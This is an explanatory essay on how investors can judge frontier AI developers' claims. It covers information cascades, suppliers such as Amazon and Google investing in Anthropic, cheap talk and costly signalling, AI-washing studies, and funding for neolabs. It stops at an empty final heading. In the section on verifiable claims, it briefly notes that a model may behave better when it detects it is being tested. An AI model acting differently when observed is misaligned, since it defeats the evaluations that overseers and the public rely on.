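Suppose investors consider, one after another, a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each investor privately forms an impression that is right two times out of three, and sees what earlier investors did but not what they thought. An investor who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own impression.

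- The first investor has nothing else to go on, so investing reveals a favourable impression.
- If the second investor's impression is unfavourable, it cancels out the first one's, and the second investor declines. Investing therefore reveals another favourable impression.
- After two investments, the third investor knows of two favourable impressions. Even if the third has an unfavourable one, the balance still favours the project, so the third invests either way.
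- The fourth investor learns nothing from the third's decision, and so is in the same position and also invests. So does everyone after that.

With these numbers, a bad project has a one in five chance of starting a cascade of investment. The chance that a project is good is 80% after two investors have backed it, and still 80% after fifty have. If ten investors had all backed it without seeing each other's choices, the odds that it was good would have been about a thousand to one.

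The model keeps the price fixed, but copying is harder to sustain when the price responds to earlier investments. Suppose the price rises after two investments to reflect the 80% chance. A third investor with an unfavourable impression puts the chance at 67% and declines to pay. Because decisions again depend on private impressions, later investors can learn from those decisions. The price is usually fixed within a funding round, so cascades are more likely within a round than across rounds.

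One firm's investment gives later investors real evidence about a developer if the firm examined information they cannot see, made its own decision and risked its own money. If a fund has reviewed a developer's customer contracts, for example, its investment is good reason to trust the revenue figures, but much less reason to trust a predicted date for AGI, which the fund could not check either. An investment is also weak evidence if the investor had already secured a low price or expected to profit in some other way.

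The sums invested in frontier AI developers are some evidence about the chance of AGI, but they do not prove that it is near. Some people outside finance think they do, reasoning that serious investors would not risk billions on nothing. If only AGI could make a stake worth 50 times its price, an investor who buys it presumably sees more than a 2% chance of AGI. Someone who had put the chance at one in a thousand should ask what the investor knows. But a 2% chance does not mean that AGI is near, and even the 2% inference fails if the developer's existing products could justify the price. Outsiders also should not treat each participant in a funding round as independent evidence, since many may have copied the lead investor.

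### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon, Google and Nvidia own shares in frontier AI developers and also sell them chips or computing power, so they get part of the money they invest back as sales.

Suppose a supplier buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends the $10 billion on computing that costs the supplier $6 billion to provide. The supplier's net cost is $6 billion, so it profits if the shares are worth more than that. A pension fund that buys the same shares for $10 billion loses money if they are worth less than $10 billion. The supplier can therefore pay a price it considers far too high and still expect to profit.

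The supplier has this advantage only if the sale adds to its total sales. If another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same computing, the supplier gives up the full $10 billion. Computing was scarce in 2026, and Anthropic expected demand to keep exceeding supply, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Suppliers probably gained little by financing purchases of capacity they could easily have sold to someone else. They had more to gain from a customer willing to commit to data centres the suppliers had yet to build.

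Investors that also sell computing to AI developers have a reason to favour the developer with the most optimistic plans, because a developer that expects slow progress will order less computing.

Amazon, for example, both invests in Anthropic and sells it computing. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion, and by the end of 2025 it had invested $8 billion through convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Amazon was investing another $5 billion and might add up to $20 billion later. In the same announcement, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing over ten years. If Anthropic buys less than the agreed minimum, it must pay the difference. Google has a similar contract with Anthropic.

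Amazon also sells Claude to its own cloud customers. It bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar from such sales in 2025, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

The table shows how much money had flowed, or could still flow, in each direction as of autumn 2026. The investment figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, and the purchase figures from Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Much of the money that could still flow comes with conditions.

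| Supplier | Already invested in Anthropic | Further money Anthropic may receive | Anthropic's minimum purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $18 billion | up to $15 billion | $110 billion |
| Google | about $23 billion | up to $40 billion | $121.3 billion |

Amazon has already invested 16% of the minimum that Anthropic must spend with it, and Google has invested 19%. If both companies paid everything in the table, those figures would rise to 30% for Amazon and about half for Google. Anthropic must get the rest from customers, lenders and other investors, so Amazon and Google are paying for only part of their own sales.

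Amazon has also gained far more from its shares than it can have earned from sales to Anthropic so far. In June, Fortune (2026) reported estimates that valued Amazon's stake at $135 billion to $160 billion. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure from all suppliers in the first half of the year. Amazon could not have known in 2023 that the shares would do so well, but the investment has paid off even without counting sales.

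### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

As of September 30, 2026, Anthropic had $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Minimum-purchase contracts with Amazon and Google made up about a quarter of this total. Other large items in the October prospectus were $161.2 billion of equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom and up to $120.5 billion for computing from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

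According to Radar Digital, $69.8 billion of this total is due within 12 months and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with payments continuing until 2045. Anthropic may never owe some of it, because contracts worth $213.8 billion either let a party terminate or depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance or a site. But the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of payments under contracts without a fixed price.

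Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the commitments due in the next 12 months. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which retells a Fortune report. It could therefore meet the first year's payments even without growth. Later payments would be harder to meet, because those due by the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year, roughly 55% more than current yearly revenue, and Anthropic must also pay salaries and other costs.

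Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, so this target is not absurd. But Anthropic has committed itself to growing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in early 2026 that a developer would go bankrupt if it bought computing for tenfold yearly growth and grew only fivefold. Suppliers with firm contracts would still have a claim on any remaining money, while shareholders could lose everything.

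### What circular financing hides

Critics call these arrangements "circular" because money goes from supplier to developer and back. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Semafor's *Anthropic agreement with Nvidia and Microsoft raises AI ‘circularity’ concerns* (2025) described companies as essentially funding their own customers.

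Circular financing can let a supplier report a profit while its cash falls. In the $10 billion example above, the supplier reports $10 billion of sales and $4 billion of profit, but has $6 billion less cash than before. Buying the shares does not reduce its profit because it records them as an asset. If the shares become worthless, it reports the $10 billion loss later, perhaps after the sales have raised its own share price.

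A developer can also face less pressure to spend carefully when its investor is also its supplier. If a supplier owns 15% of a developer and earns 40 cents on each dollar of computing it sells, then a dollar the developer wastes on that computing costs the supplier 15 cents through its stake and leaves it about 25 cents ahead. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes too far, however, in arguing that the pressure disappears entirely. The other shareholders still lose money from the waste, and Anthropic can make Amazon, Google and Nvidia compete for its business because it uses chips from all three.

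The paper also criticizes Amazon for valuing its Anthropic stake with internal models. Amazon told Fortune that it had raised the value because of Anthropic's Series G funding round and the conversion of some of its notes into shares. A new share price is better evidence of the stake's value than a model alone, although supplier-investors may have helped set that price too.

Some of the risk lies in debt outside a developer's own borrowing. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to lend $63 billion to a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. According to UA.News, Broadcom has promised to cover up to about $43 billion of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom may also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through convertible notes to help it make the lease payments. A large order for Broadcom's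 chips is therefore partly evidence that Broadcom is willing to bear risk.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of equity investment, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of future purchases (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). The IMF is concerned that if a developer fails, the supplier's shares will at the same time fall in value, its loans will become harder to recover and it will lose expected sales. According to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*, the IMF also found that the investors in these deals were generally financially sound. In April, the IMF had described the effect of circular financing on financial stability as modest.

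The money that ordinary customers pay for Claude does not come from circular financing. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of its computing bill went on serving customers. That is under $3 billion, so revenue was several times the computing cost of serving customers. Some of the revenue may have come from the cloud companies that supply Anthropic's computing, since Anthropic describes them as customers as well as investors. But when they resell Claude, the money ultimately comes from the businesses that use it.

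Most of the cash investors put into Anthropic had not gone back to suppliers by mid-2026. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in the newsletter thezvi, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Customers' payments had covered most of its costs up to then. The larger circular flows are in contracts for later years.

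### The case for supplier finance

Many industries use supplier finance. Carmakers lend customers the money to buy cars, and chipmakers had guaranteed the value of equipment before the Broadcom deal (Khaleej Times, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, 2026). Supplier finance lets a growing company get equipment before it has the cash to buy it. Anthropic also presents its ties to the cloud companies as an advantage, because their sales staff already serve the businesses it wants to reach.

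Suppliers may also be the best-informed investors a developer can find. Amazon knows how much computing Anthropic uses and how many of its own cloud customers pay for Claude. Google trains rival models and can judge Anthropic's technical work better than a pension fund could. If Anthropic failed, both would lose a large customer as well as their stake, so they have reason to look closely before investing. Once they have invested, the prospect of losing both may tempt them to keep a struggling developer going.

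Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Chase, argued in October 2025 that AI spending had stronger finances and clearer revenue sources behind it than the dot-com boom did, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). Anthropic's growth since then supports this view. Aliaga also cautioned that nobody yet knew how long the chips and data centres would stay useful, which matters greatly for contracts that run until 2045.

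When computing suppliers invest in AI developers, their expertise makes the investment better evidence of demand for computing than of the arrival of AGI. Google and Amazon can do very well if developers buy computing for the next ten years and never build AGI.

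## When a developer's claim tells investors anything

A claim gives investors information only if developers with poor prospects are less likely than others to make it. If every developer would make the same claim, investors learn nothing from hearing it, even when it is true.

### Two developers, one announcement

Two developers each announce that they will build AGI within two years. Either would be worth $200 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The strong developer has a 50% chance, so it is worth $100 billion on average. The weak one has a 10% chance and is worth $20 billion. Each knows its own chances, but investors cannot tell the two apart.

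The owners of a strong developer and a weak one are each selling a tenth of their company. The strong developer's tenth is worth $10 billion and the weak one's $2 billion, but investors can't tell which is which, so they pay the average of $6 billion for either. Investors break even overall, but the strong developer's owners receive $4 billion too little and the weak developer's owners $4 billion too much.

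The strong developer's owners may refuse to sell at $6 billion. If they do, only the weak developer is left, and investors who realise this will pay no more than $2 billion. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described the same process in the used-car market, where only the owners know which cars are bad.

In Akerlof's numerical example, with dollar figures added, the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from nothing to $20,000. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of $10,000, owners offer only the cars they value at less than that. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody pays $10,000. At $6,000, the cars on offer average $3,000 to their owners and $4,500 to buyers. The same thing happens at any price, so nobody sells a car, although every sale would have benefited both sides. Akerlof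 considered this lost trade the main cost of dishonesty, because it falls on honest sellers as well as on the buyers who get cheated.

The market for shares in frontier AI developers has not collapsed like this. Investors can sort developers roughly by checking their revenue and released models. Strong developers also can't easily hold back their shares, because they have to pay for computing. They still lose money by selling at the average price. The strong developer in the example gives up 10% of the company for $6 billion, when 6% would have been enough at a fair price.

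Akerlof also listed remedies, including guarantees and brand names. Square gave some investors such a guarantee when it promised them a minimum share price, which moved risk to its other shareholders. A brand name helps because dissatisfied buyers can stop buying from that company.

### How much investors can learn from cheap talk

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it takes no expense or effort and brings the speaker no direct penalty, even if it is false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry information, and that it can carry more when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer. When their interests differ, the speaker reveals only a range that contains the truth.

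Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and a developer knows when. Investors want an accurate estimate. The developer wants them to expect AGI one year too early, which would bring in more money without disappointing them too badly later. If investors believed exact dates, the developer would always name a date one year early. Investors would learn to add a year, the developer would then name dates two years early, and soon investors could learn nothing from exact dates.

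A vaguer statement can remain credible. If the developer can say only "within seven years" or "later", investors who hear "within seven years" expect AGI in 3.5 years on average, and those who hear "later" expect it in 8.5.

- A developer that knows AGI is six years away wants investors to expect five. Because 3.5 is closer to five than 8.5 is, it truthfully says "within seven years".
- A developer that knows AGI is eight years away wants investors to expect seven. Because 8.5 is closer to seven than 3.5 is, it truthfully says "later".
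- A developer that knows AGI is exactly seven years away wants investors to expect six, which is halfway between 3.5 and 8.5, so it has no preference. This is why the dividing line has to be at seven.

In this example, the dividing line is at five years plus twice the number of years by which the developer wants investors' estimates to be too early. If it wants them to be two years too early, the line is at nine years, and investors learn very little from the claim "within nine years". If it wants them to be two and a half years too early, the line reaches ten years, and investors learn nothing from the developer's statements.

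If developers want the highest share price today regardless of the truth, weak and strong ones will both make whichever claim raises the price most, so investors can't use the claim to tell them apart. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a speaker can reveal everything if both sides want the same outcome, but talk is worthless if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Developers and their investors fall between these extremes because both benefit if the company succeeds, but they have opposite interests when they negotiate the price.

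People may be somewhat more honest than Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. In the laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, speakers revealed less as their interests diverged from the listeners', as the theory implies, but still more than it predicted. Investors should be careful about relying on this when billions of dollars are at stake.

### What makes a signal costly

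Actions can convey information that words cannot. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined employers who cannot tell which workers produce 2 units of value and which produce 1. Education does not make anyone more productive in this example, but the more productive workers need half as much effort to get the same amount of it.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The education raises a worker's pay by 1, but it costs a more productive worker 0.75 and a less productive one 1.5. Only the more productive workers find it worthwhile, so employers are right to treat education as a sign of productivity.

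The two AI developers face the same kind of choice. If investors treat a developer that takes some action as strong, and one that does not as weak, taking the action raises the price of the shares on sale from $2 billion to $10 billion. It separates the two developers only if:

cost to the strong developer < $8 billion < cost to the weak developer

A high cost alone does not make an action informative. If the action costs each developer $5 billion, they have the same reason to take or avoid it, and investors cannot tell them apart from it.

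Spence also noted that signalling can leave even the better workers worse off. Suppose an action costs the strong developer $5 billion and the weak one $9 billion. After taking it, the strong developer's owners are left with $5 billion, less than the $6 billion they would have received if the action didn't exist. They still take it, because investors would otherwise assume the developer was weak and pay only $2 billion.

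### Four actions that might separate them

#### A public demonstration

The strong developer can let the public try its model for, say, $100 million. The weak developer would have to fake a demonstration. Suppose this also costs $100 million, and there is a 20% chance that someone exposes the fake before the sale, leaving the shares unsaleable. Faking would net the weak developer $7.9 billion on average, compared with $2 billion if it were honest. Investors can rely on a demonstration to tell the two developers apart only if the chance of exposure is above 79%.

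A developer's claim about a model that anyone can use tells investors something, because many people will try the model on their own tasks. Investors may learn nothing from a video or a score on one test. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) reports that in 2015 the Chinese technology company Baidu was caught cheating on a well-known image recognition test to support its marketing. A demonstration can also mislead investors when the developer hasn't cheated. In 2018, Microsoft claimed that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) recounts that outside researchers found this was not true when they compared whole documents or used expert translators.

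Even an honest demonstration establishes only what a model can do now. Investors still have to judge how far that is from AGI.

#### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can examine models that a developer has not released. Suppose an evaluation costs the developer $500 million in staff time and the risk of leaks. A strong developer always passes, and a weak one passes by mistake one time in ten. The weak developer will also apply, because a 10% chance of an extra $7 billion or so is worth more than the $500 million cost, and failing otherwise leaves it no worse off than admitting weakness. Agreeing to an evaluation therefore proves little, but passing it raises the chance that a developer is strong from 50% to 91%.

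A favourable report from an evaluator is less informative if the developer can hide bad ones. Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of mistakenly giving a weak developer a favourable report. If their mistakes are independent, a weak developer that tries five evaluators has a 41% chance of getting at least one favourable report. Investors need to know who chose the evaluators and whether the developer could stop them from publishing.

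If developers can withhold results but cannot falsify them, investors can also learn from silence. Suppose five developers have scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and investors assume that any silent developer has the average score of 70. The developers with 80 and 90 publish. The average of the other three is 60, so the developer with 70 publishes. That lowers the average to 55, so the developer with 60 publishes too. Only the developer with 50 stays silent, and investors can infer that its score is the lowest. Lecture notes from MIT call this the "full disclosure principle" and describe it as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a range, since in many real cases lying is possible but costly.

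A developer's silence is harder to interpret when publishing helps competitors, because a strong developer may have good reasons to keep a promising result secret. Ju notes in *Caught up in the AI rat race* that competition might lead companies to understate their AI investments, which Ju calls "AI hushing".

#### Accepting legal liability

Suppose the law fined a developer's owners $10 billion if they predicted AGI within two years and it did not arrive. The strong developer's owners would expect to pay $5 billion on average and the weak developer's owners $9 billion, so only the strong developer would make the prediction. But the fine deters the weak developer only if its owners can pay it. If they have only $3 billion to lose, their expected fine falls to $2.7 billion and the weak developer makes the prediction too.

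Securities law generally does not punish an honest forecast for being wrong. Scholars disagree about where acceptable optimism ends and deception begins, especially for early-stage technology, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* (2026). Investors sued the software company GitLab after it issued a disappointing forecast in March 2024 and its shares fell about 21% in a day. They alleged that its statements about AI had concealed problems in the business. The court dismissed the case and entered final judgment in January 2026, according to *AI Washing*, an article by the law firm Wiley.

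False statements about the present carry more legal risk. US prosecutors have charged Marcus Cobb, of the payments company Mozaic, with defrauding a Boston private equity firm over two years. Legal commentator Sarah Abrams writes that the indictment accuses Cobb of using a story about AI and inventing nearly everything important about the business. An indictment is not a finding of guilt.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also brought civil cases. Schroeder (2026) cites its March 2024 charges against two investment advisers over claims about their use of AI, which the firms settled for a total of $400,000. A penalty of that size would not deter a company that expected to gain billions from a false claim. Companies also face stricter liability for what they say in a prospectus than for most of what they say elsewhere.

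#### A binding promise to pause

Suppose a developer promises to stop training for a year if its systems reach a dangerous level of ability, and that the pause would cost its owners $10 billion. If a strong developer has a 50% chance of reaching that level and a weak one has a 10% chance, the promise costs the strong developer's owners $5 billion on average and the weak developer's owners $1 billion. Because the promise is cheaper for the weak developer, investors cannot take it as proof that a developer is close to AGI.

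A promise to pause could support a safety claim instead. Suppose a developer must pause, at a cost of $10 billion, if its model fails an outside safety test. If a careful developer has a 20% chance of failing and a careless one 90%, the promise costs them $2 billion and $9 billion on average. If investors would pay $8 billion more for the shares of a careful developer, only the careful developer would make the promise. But investors may not value safety that highly. And if developers can cancel the promise when it becomes inconvenient, a careless developer can make it too, so investors learn nothing from it.

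#### When the weak developer believes its own claim

These calculations use each developer's real chances, but founders act on what they believe. Suppose the weak developer's founder is overoptimistic and thinks it has a 50% chance of building AGI. The founder then expects to pay an average of $5 billion in fines for a failed prediction, not $9 billion, and makes the prediction. Penalties, like concern for reputation, can therefore deter exaggeration without deterring overoptimistic claims. Demonstrations and outside tests can expose both, because their results do not depend on what the founder believes.

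### Evidence from AI washing

AI washing means overstating a company's use of AI or expertise in it to attract investors or customers. An early case was ScaleFactor, a startup that attracted investors by saying its AI could replace small businesses' accountants. Raji and colleagues recount that, according to former employees, dozens of human accountants did most of the work by hand.

Talk about AI has since become too common to distinguish one company from another. Two thirds of S&P 500 companies mention AI in their annual reports, up from 28% in 2021, according to *AI-washing moves from hype to liability* (Ram, 2026). Announcements can still move share prices, however. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose 600% after it vaguely announced a move into AI in April 2026 (Dhanorkar, 2026).

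#### Talk and investment at Chinese companies

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, compared what roughly 2,300 listed Chinese companies said about AI with what they invested. The study covers 2018 to mid-2025 and excludes financial and information technology companies. Wen and Guo scored each company's talk by counting 142 AI terms in its reports and presentations, then used an AI model to judge whether the charts and images supported the text. Surrounding bold claims with generic pictures could nearly double a company's score. The model's judgements correlated closely (0.81) with those of human raters on 500 documents.

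The investment score combined the quality of a company's patents, its spending on software and similar assets, and the share of its payroll that went to technical research staff. These measures also include investment in technology other than AI, so some companies with high scores may have done little with AI.

Companies that talked more about AI tended to invest more. But when a company talked about AI more than it usually did, this did not predict a rise in its investment over the next year. Among companies that had more difficulty raising money, talking about it more than usual predicted slightly lower investment.

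Wen and Guo classed a company as AI washing in a given quarter if its talk was in the top 30% for its industry and its investment over the next four quarters was below the industry median. 12.4% of cases met both conditions. That figure is weak evidence of how common AI washing is, because 15% of cases would meet both conditions if talk and investment were unrelated.

A one-standard-deviation increase in how much a company talked about AI was associated with an extra return of about 1.3% on its shares in the days around an earnings announcement. Over 180 days, the same increase had no significant effect on returns overall, but among companies classed as AI washing it was associated with returns about 7 percentage points lower.

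Investors' disappointment is one explanation for the later fall in share prices. But Wen and Guo identified AI washing partly from investment in the following year, which investors could not yet see, so some of the companies they identified may have sincerely planned to invest and then run into trouble. That trouble would have reduced both their investment and their share price.

#### US companies and share sales

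Li (*AI Washing*, 2025) studied 721 US companies and also excluded the technology industry. Li measured talk about AI from managers' prepared remarks on quarterly earnings calls, and investment in AI from the number of employees whose résumés show that they work on it. The results resemble those from China, as the table shows. All returns are for an increase of one standard deviation in talk or investment, and the US figures come from a later version of the study.

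| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2016 to mid-2024 | 2018 to mid-2025 |
| Talk: return around the earnings announcement | +0.2% | +1.3% |
| Talk: later return | −1.9% within a year | about −7% over 180 days, AI-washing companies only |
| Real investment: later return | +9.3% over 12 months | +4.9% over 180 days |

The later version also examined earnings calls held in the week before a company sold new shares. Li found that managers talked much more about AI on these calls, but their companies did not hire more AI staff. Investors rewarded this talk roughly seven times as much as they did at other times. If the usual reward is 0.2%, the reward before a share sale is roughly 1.4%, or $14 million on a sale of $1 billion of shares.

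Companies may talk about AI before selling shares for the innocent reason that they need the money for an AI project. Li's finding that talk did not predict more AI hiring even two years later makes this less convincing as a general explanation. But some companies may have sincerely planned projects and later dropped them.

#### Which investors sold

In China, investors who trade frequently bought more shares in companies that talked a lot about AI, and more still if those companies were AI washing. Long-term investors, such as social security funds and large mutual funds, held more shares in companies that invested in AI. Among AI-washing companies, they held fewer shares in those that talked about AI more. Wen and Guo think long-term investors learn the truth by visiting companies, but their regressions do not include visits.

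In the US, Li found that funds specializing in AI also favoured companies that employed more AI staff, and gave less weight to talk about AI that wasn't backed by hiring. Expert investors can therefore see through some claims that move the share price in the short run.

Investors might also check how a company behaved in earlier booms. Wen and Guo found that the companies they classed as AI washing had also talked more than their industry peers about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, without later building related businesses.

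### Why frontier developers may be different

Both studies excluded the companies most like frontier AI developers. A manufacturer can say that AI is transforming its factories, and outsiders can't easily check. But anyone can try Claude or ChatGPT, and customers who keep paying for them provide more evidence that they are useful. A leading developer would therefore find it much harder than a manufacturer to pretend to have good AI.

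Frontier developers also differ in the investors they sell to. A listed company may need to impress thousands of people for only a few days to raise its share price. A private developer negotiates with a few large investors, some of which build AI themselves. Kurlat and Scheuer (2019), in *Signaling to Experts*, added better-informed employers to Spence's model and found that some highly productive workers then skip the costly signal and take jobs with employers who can recognise their ability. A strong developer might likewise raise money from Google without first proving itself to other investors.

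Claims about AGI are in one way even harder to check than a manufacturer's claims. Li could use résumés from two years later to see whether a company had hired anyone to work on AI, but there is no similar record for checking a forecast of AGI in five years. The studies of AI washing are therefore more relevant to timeline claims, and to young companies without a product, than to claims about models that people already use.

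### Proposals to make claims verifiable

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and a large group of colleagues from companies, universities and nonprofits proposed ways for AI developers to support their claims with evidence. They defined a verifiable claim as a statement that could prove false and for which people can offer evidence and arguments. They compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust aircraft because of laws, standards and inspections rather than manufacturers' advertised commitment to safety.

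Their ten recommendations fall into three groups:

- Institutions: outside audits, "red teams" that try to make a system misbehave, rewards for people who report flaws, and sharing information about incidents.
- Software: records of how developers built and used a system, research into how models work internally, and tools that protect private data.
- Hardware: secure chips, precise measurement of the computing a project uses, and public funding so that academics can afford to test companies' claims.

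Rewards for reporting flaws are a good example of a costly signal. Suppose two developers each promise $1 million for every serious flaw that outsiders find. A developer whose system has three such flaws risks paying $3 million, while one whose system has 300 risks paying $300 million. The promise is informative if the developer has to pay and cannot decide which flaws count.

Leading developers have adopted some of these ideas. They now use outside red teams, and several offer rewards to people who get around their models' safeguards. In 2023, Britain set up a government institute to test frontier models. These measures provide better evidence about current systems than a company's word alone, although a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

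Anthropic's published figure for the share of its research computing that goes to safety covers only one week, so it is weak evidence about a whole year. Anthropic left its safety spending out of its prospectus. Under the full disclosure principle, investors should suspect that the spending is unimpressive, but Anthropic may also have left it out to hide its research budget from competitors, or because it finds it hard to decide which work counts as safety.

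US regulators have considered a narrower approach. An SEC advisory committee proposed requiring companies to make more specific AI claims and support them with evidence, according to Abrams. SEC chair Paul Atkins has suggested that existing rules are enough. The Regulatory Review also describes a concern that new requirements would discourage innovation by making companies disclose information that changes quickly and is hard to evaluate.

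Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that people cannot verify every important claim. Investors cannot yet verify a developer's predicted date for AGI, but the developer can make related predictions that they can check sooner. A developer that expects AGI in two years could say what its models will be able to do in six months and let an outside evaluator choose the tasks. Suppose a strong developer has an 80% chance of meeting such a target and a weak one 30%. If investors initially think a developer is equally likely to be strong or weak, one success raises the chance that it is strong to 73%. Three successes in a row raise it to 95%, if the results are independent.

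## Funding researchers before they have a product

Backers of neolabs usually have no sales or released models to examine, and some cannot judge the research, so they look at where the founders worked, what they built there and who has agreed to join them. The four neolabs described below had raised at least $12 billion by December 2026.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Its only planned product is a safe superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. SSI raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a valuation of $32 billion, according to Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

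Sutskever has promised investors little. He said on a podcast in November 2025 that he had some ideas he thought were promising and wanted to investigate them. Mint notes that he did not promise a breakthrough, a product or revenue. SSI's funding therefore does not fit well with the idea that money goes to whoever makes the most confident forecast. The company's aim is extremely ambitious, but its investors seem to have backed it because of Sutskever's record, which includes work on the systems that led to ChatGPT.

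In July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI after getting "rare access" to its research. Neither company disclosed the amount, but CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* cites a person briefed on the deal who put it at $5 billion. Nvidia has the expertise to judge what it saw, so its investment is better evidence than one based on Sutskever's reputation. But the deal came together within weeks, and SSI will use Nvidia's systems to increase its computing power about tenfold. Nvidia may therefore profit from sales to SSI even if its SSI shares do badly.

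### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. By July it had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. *Mira Murati's record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible* (Hinchliffe, 2025) describes this as the largest seed round (a startup's first major funding round) in history.

The company had no product. Observer's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s A.I. Startup Hits $12B Valuation* (2025) reported that Murati had said publicly that it was building AI that works with the way people naturally communicate and would release a first product within months. Investors backed the round largely because of the prestige of Murati and the former OpenAI researchers who had joined her, according to Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones*.

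Three of Thinking Machines' co-founders soon left. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz went to OpenAI in January 2026. The company had been seeking money at a valuation of about $50 billion, but that round never closed. Mint reports that the departures rattled investors, who began to question AI founders more closely about their motives. Dave Munichiello of the venture firm GV wanted to know whether founders would stay for ten years or had "four houses that they need to pay".

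Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital, another venture firm, doubted neolabs for a different reason. Garg expected the vast majority to produce something only slightly better than existing models, and customers would have little reason to buy it.

Investors can now test some of what Thinking Machines has made. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers adapt AI models to their own tasks. In July 2026 it released Inkling, a model that anyone can download. The company described Inkling as "not the strongest overall model available today", according to The Indian Express's *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. Cadena 3 puts the company's annual revenue at more than $100 million.

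In November, Thinking Machines was close to raising $5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). That valuation is up to 400 times its annual revenue, compared with about 35 times for OpenAI in March and 20 times for Anthropic in May. In September, Nvidia was expected to supply about half of the money, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026).

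According to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026), a third of the team had left by then, though the company had also hired. Investors were prepared to invest at more than three times its 2025 valuation even though it had lost several of the people who first attracted them. Their faith in the original team cannot explain that increase, but the company's products, revenue and access to Nvidia's chips might explain part of it.

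### Flapping Airplanes

The founders of Flapping Airplanes had much shorter records. Ben Spector was a 25-year-old doctoral student at Stanford when he approached investors in the autumn of 2025. His brother Asher had recently completed a doctorate in statistics, and the third founder, Aidan Smith, was 21. They had an idea for training AI models with less data, but no product in mind and no near-term plan to make money. In January 2026 they raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, or about $136 million for each of the company's 11 employees.

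Two of the investors published their reasons for investing. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* describes Ben Spector as the kind of founder one wants to back "no matter what they are working on". Sequoia also argued on technical grounds that AI developers are running out of training data. It expected some of the research to take five to ten years, so it was not paying for a promise of imminent AGI.

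GV's *Better Wings* praises Spector's earlier work running Prod, a startup incubator whose companies had reached a combined value of more than $50 billion. That record is relevant, though it is for finding talented founders rather than training models. GV also cites the participation of firms that had backed the established AI developers, which is weak evidence if those firms relied on one another's judgement.

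By October, Flapping Airplanes had raised another $1 billion at a reported valuation of $6 billion, according to UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*. By then, its founders had described software that lets a graphics chip train one model while running another, so the chip sits idle less often. Such software could make training cheaper, but it does not show that the company can train a good model on much less data, though investors may have seen evidence of that in private.

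### Discovery Loop

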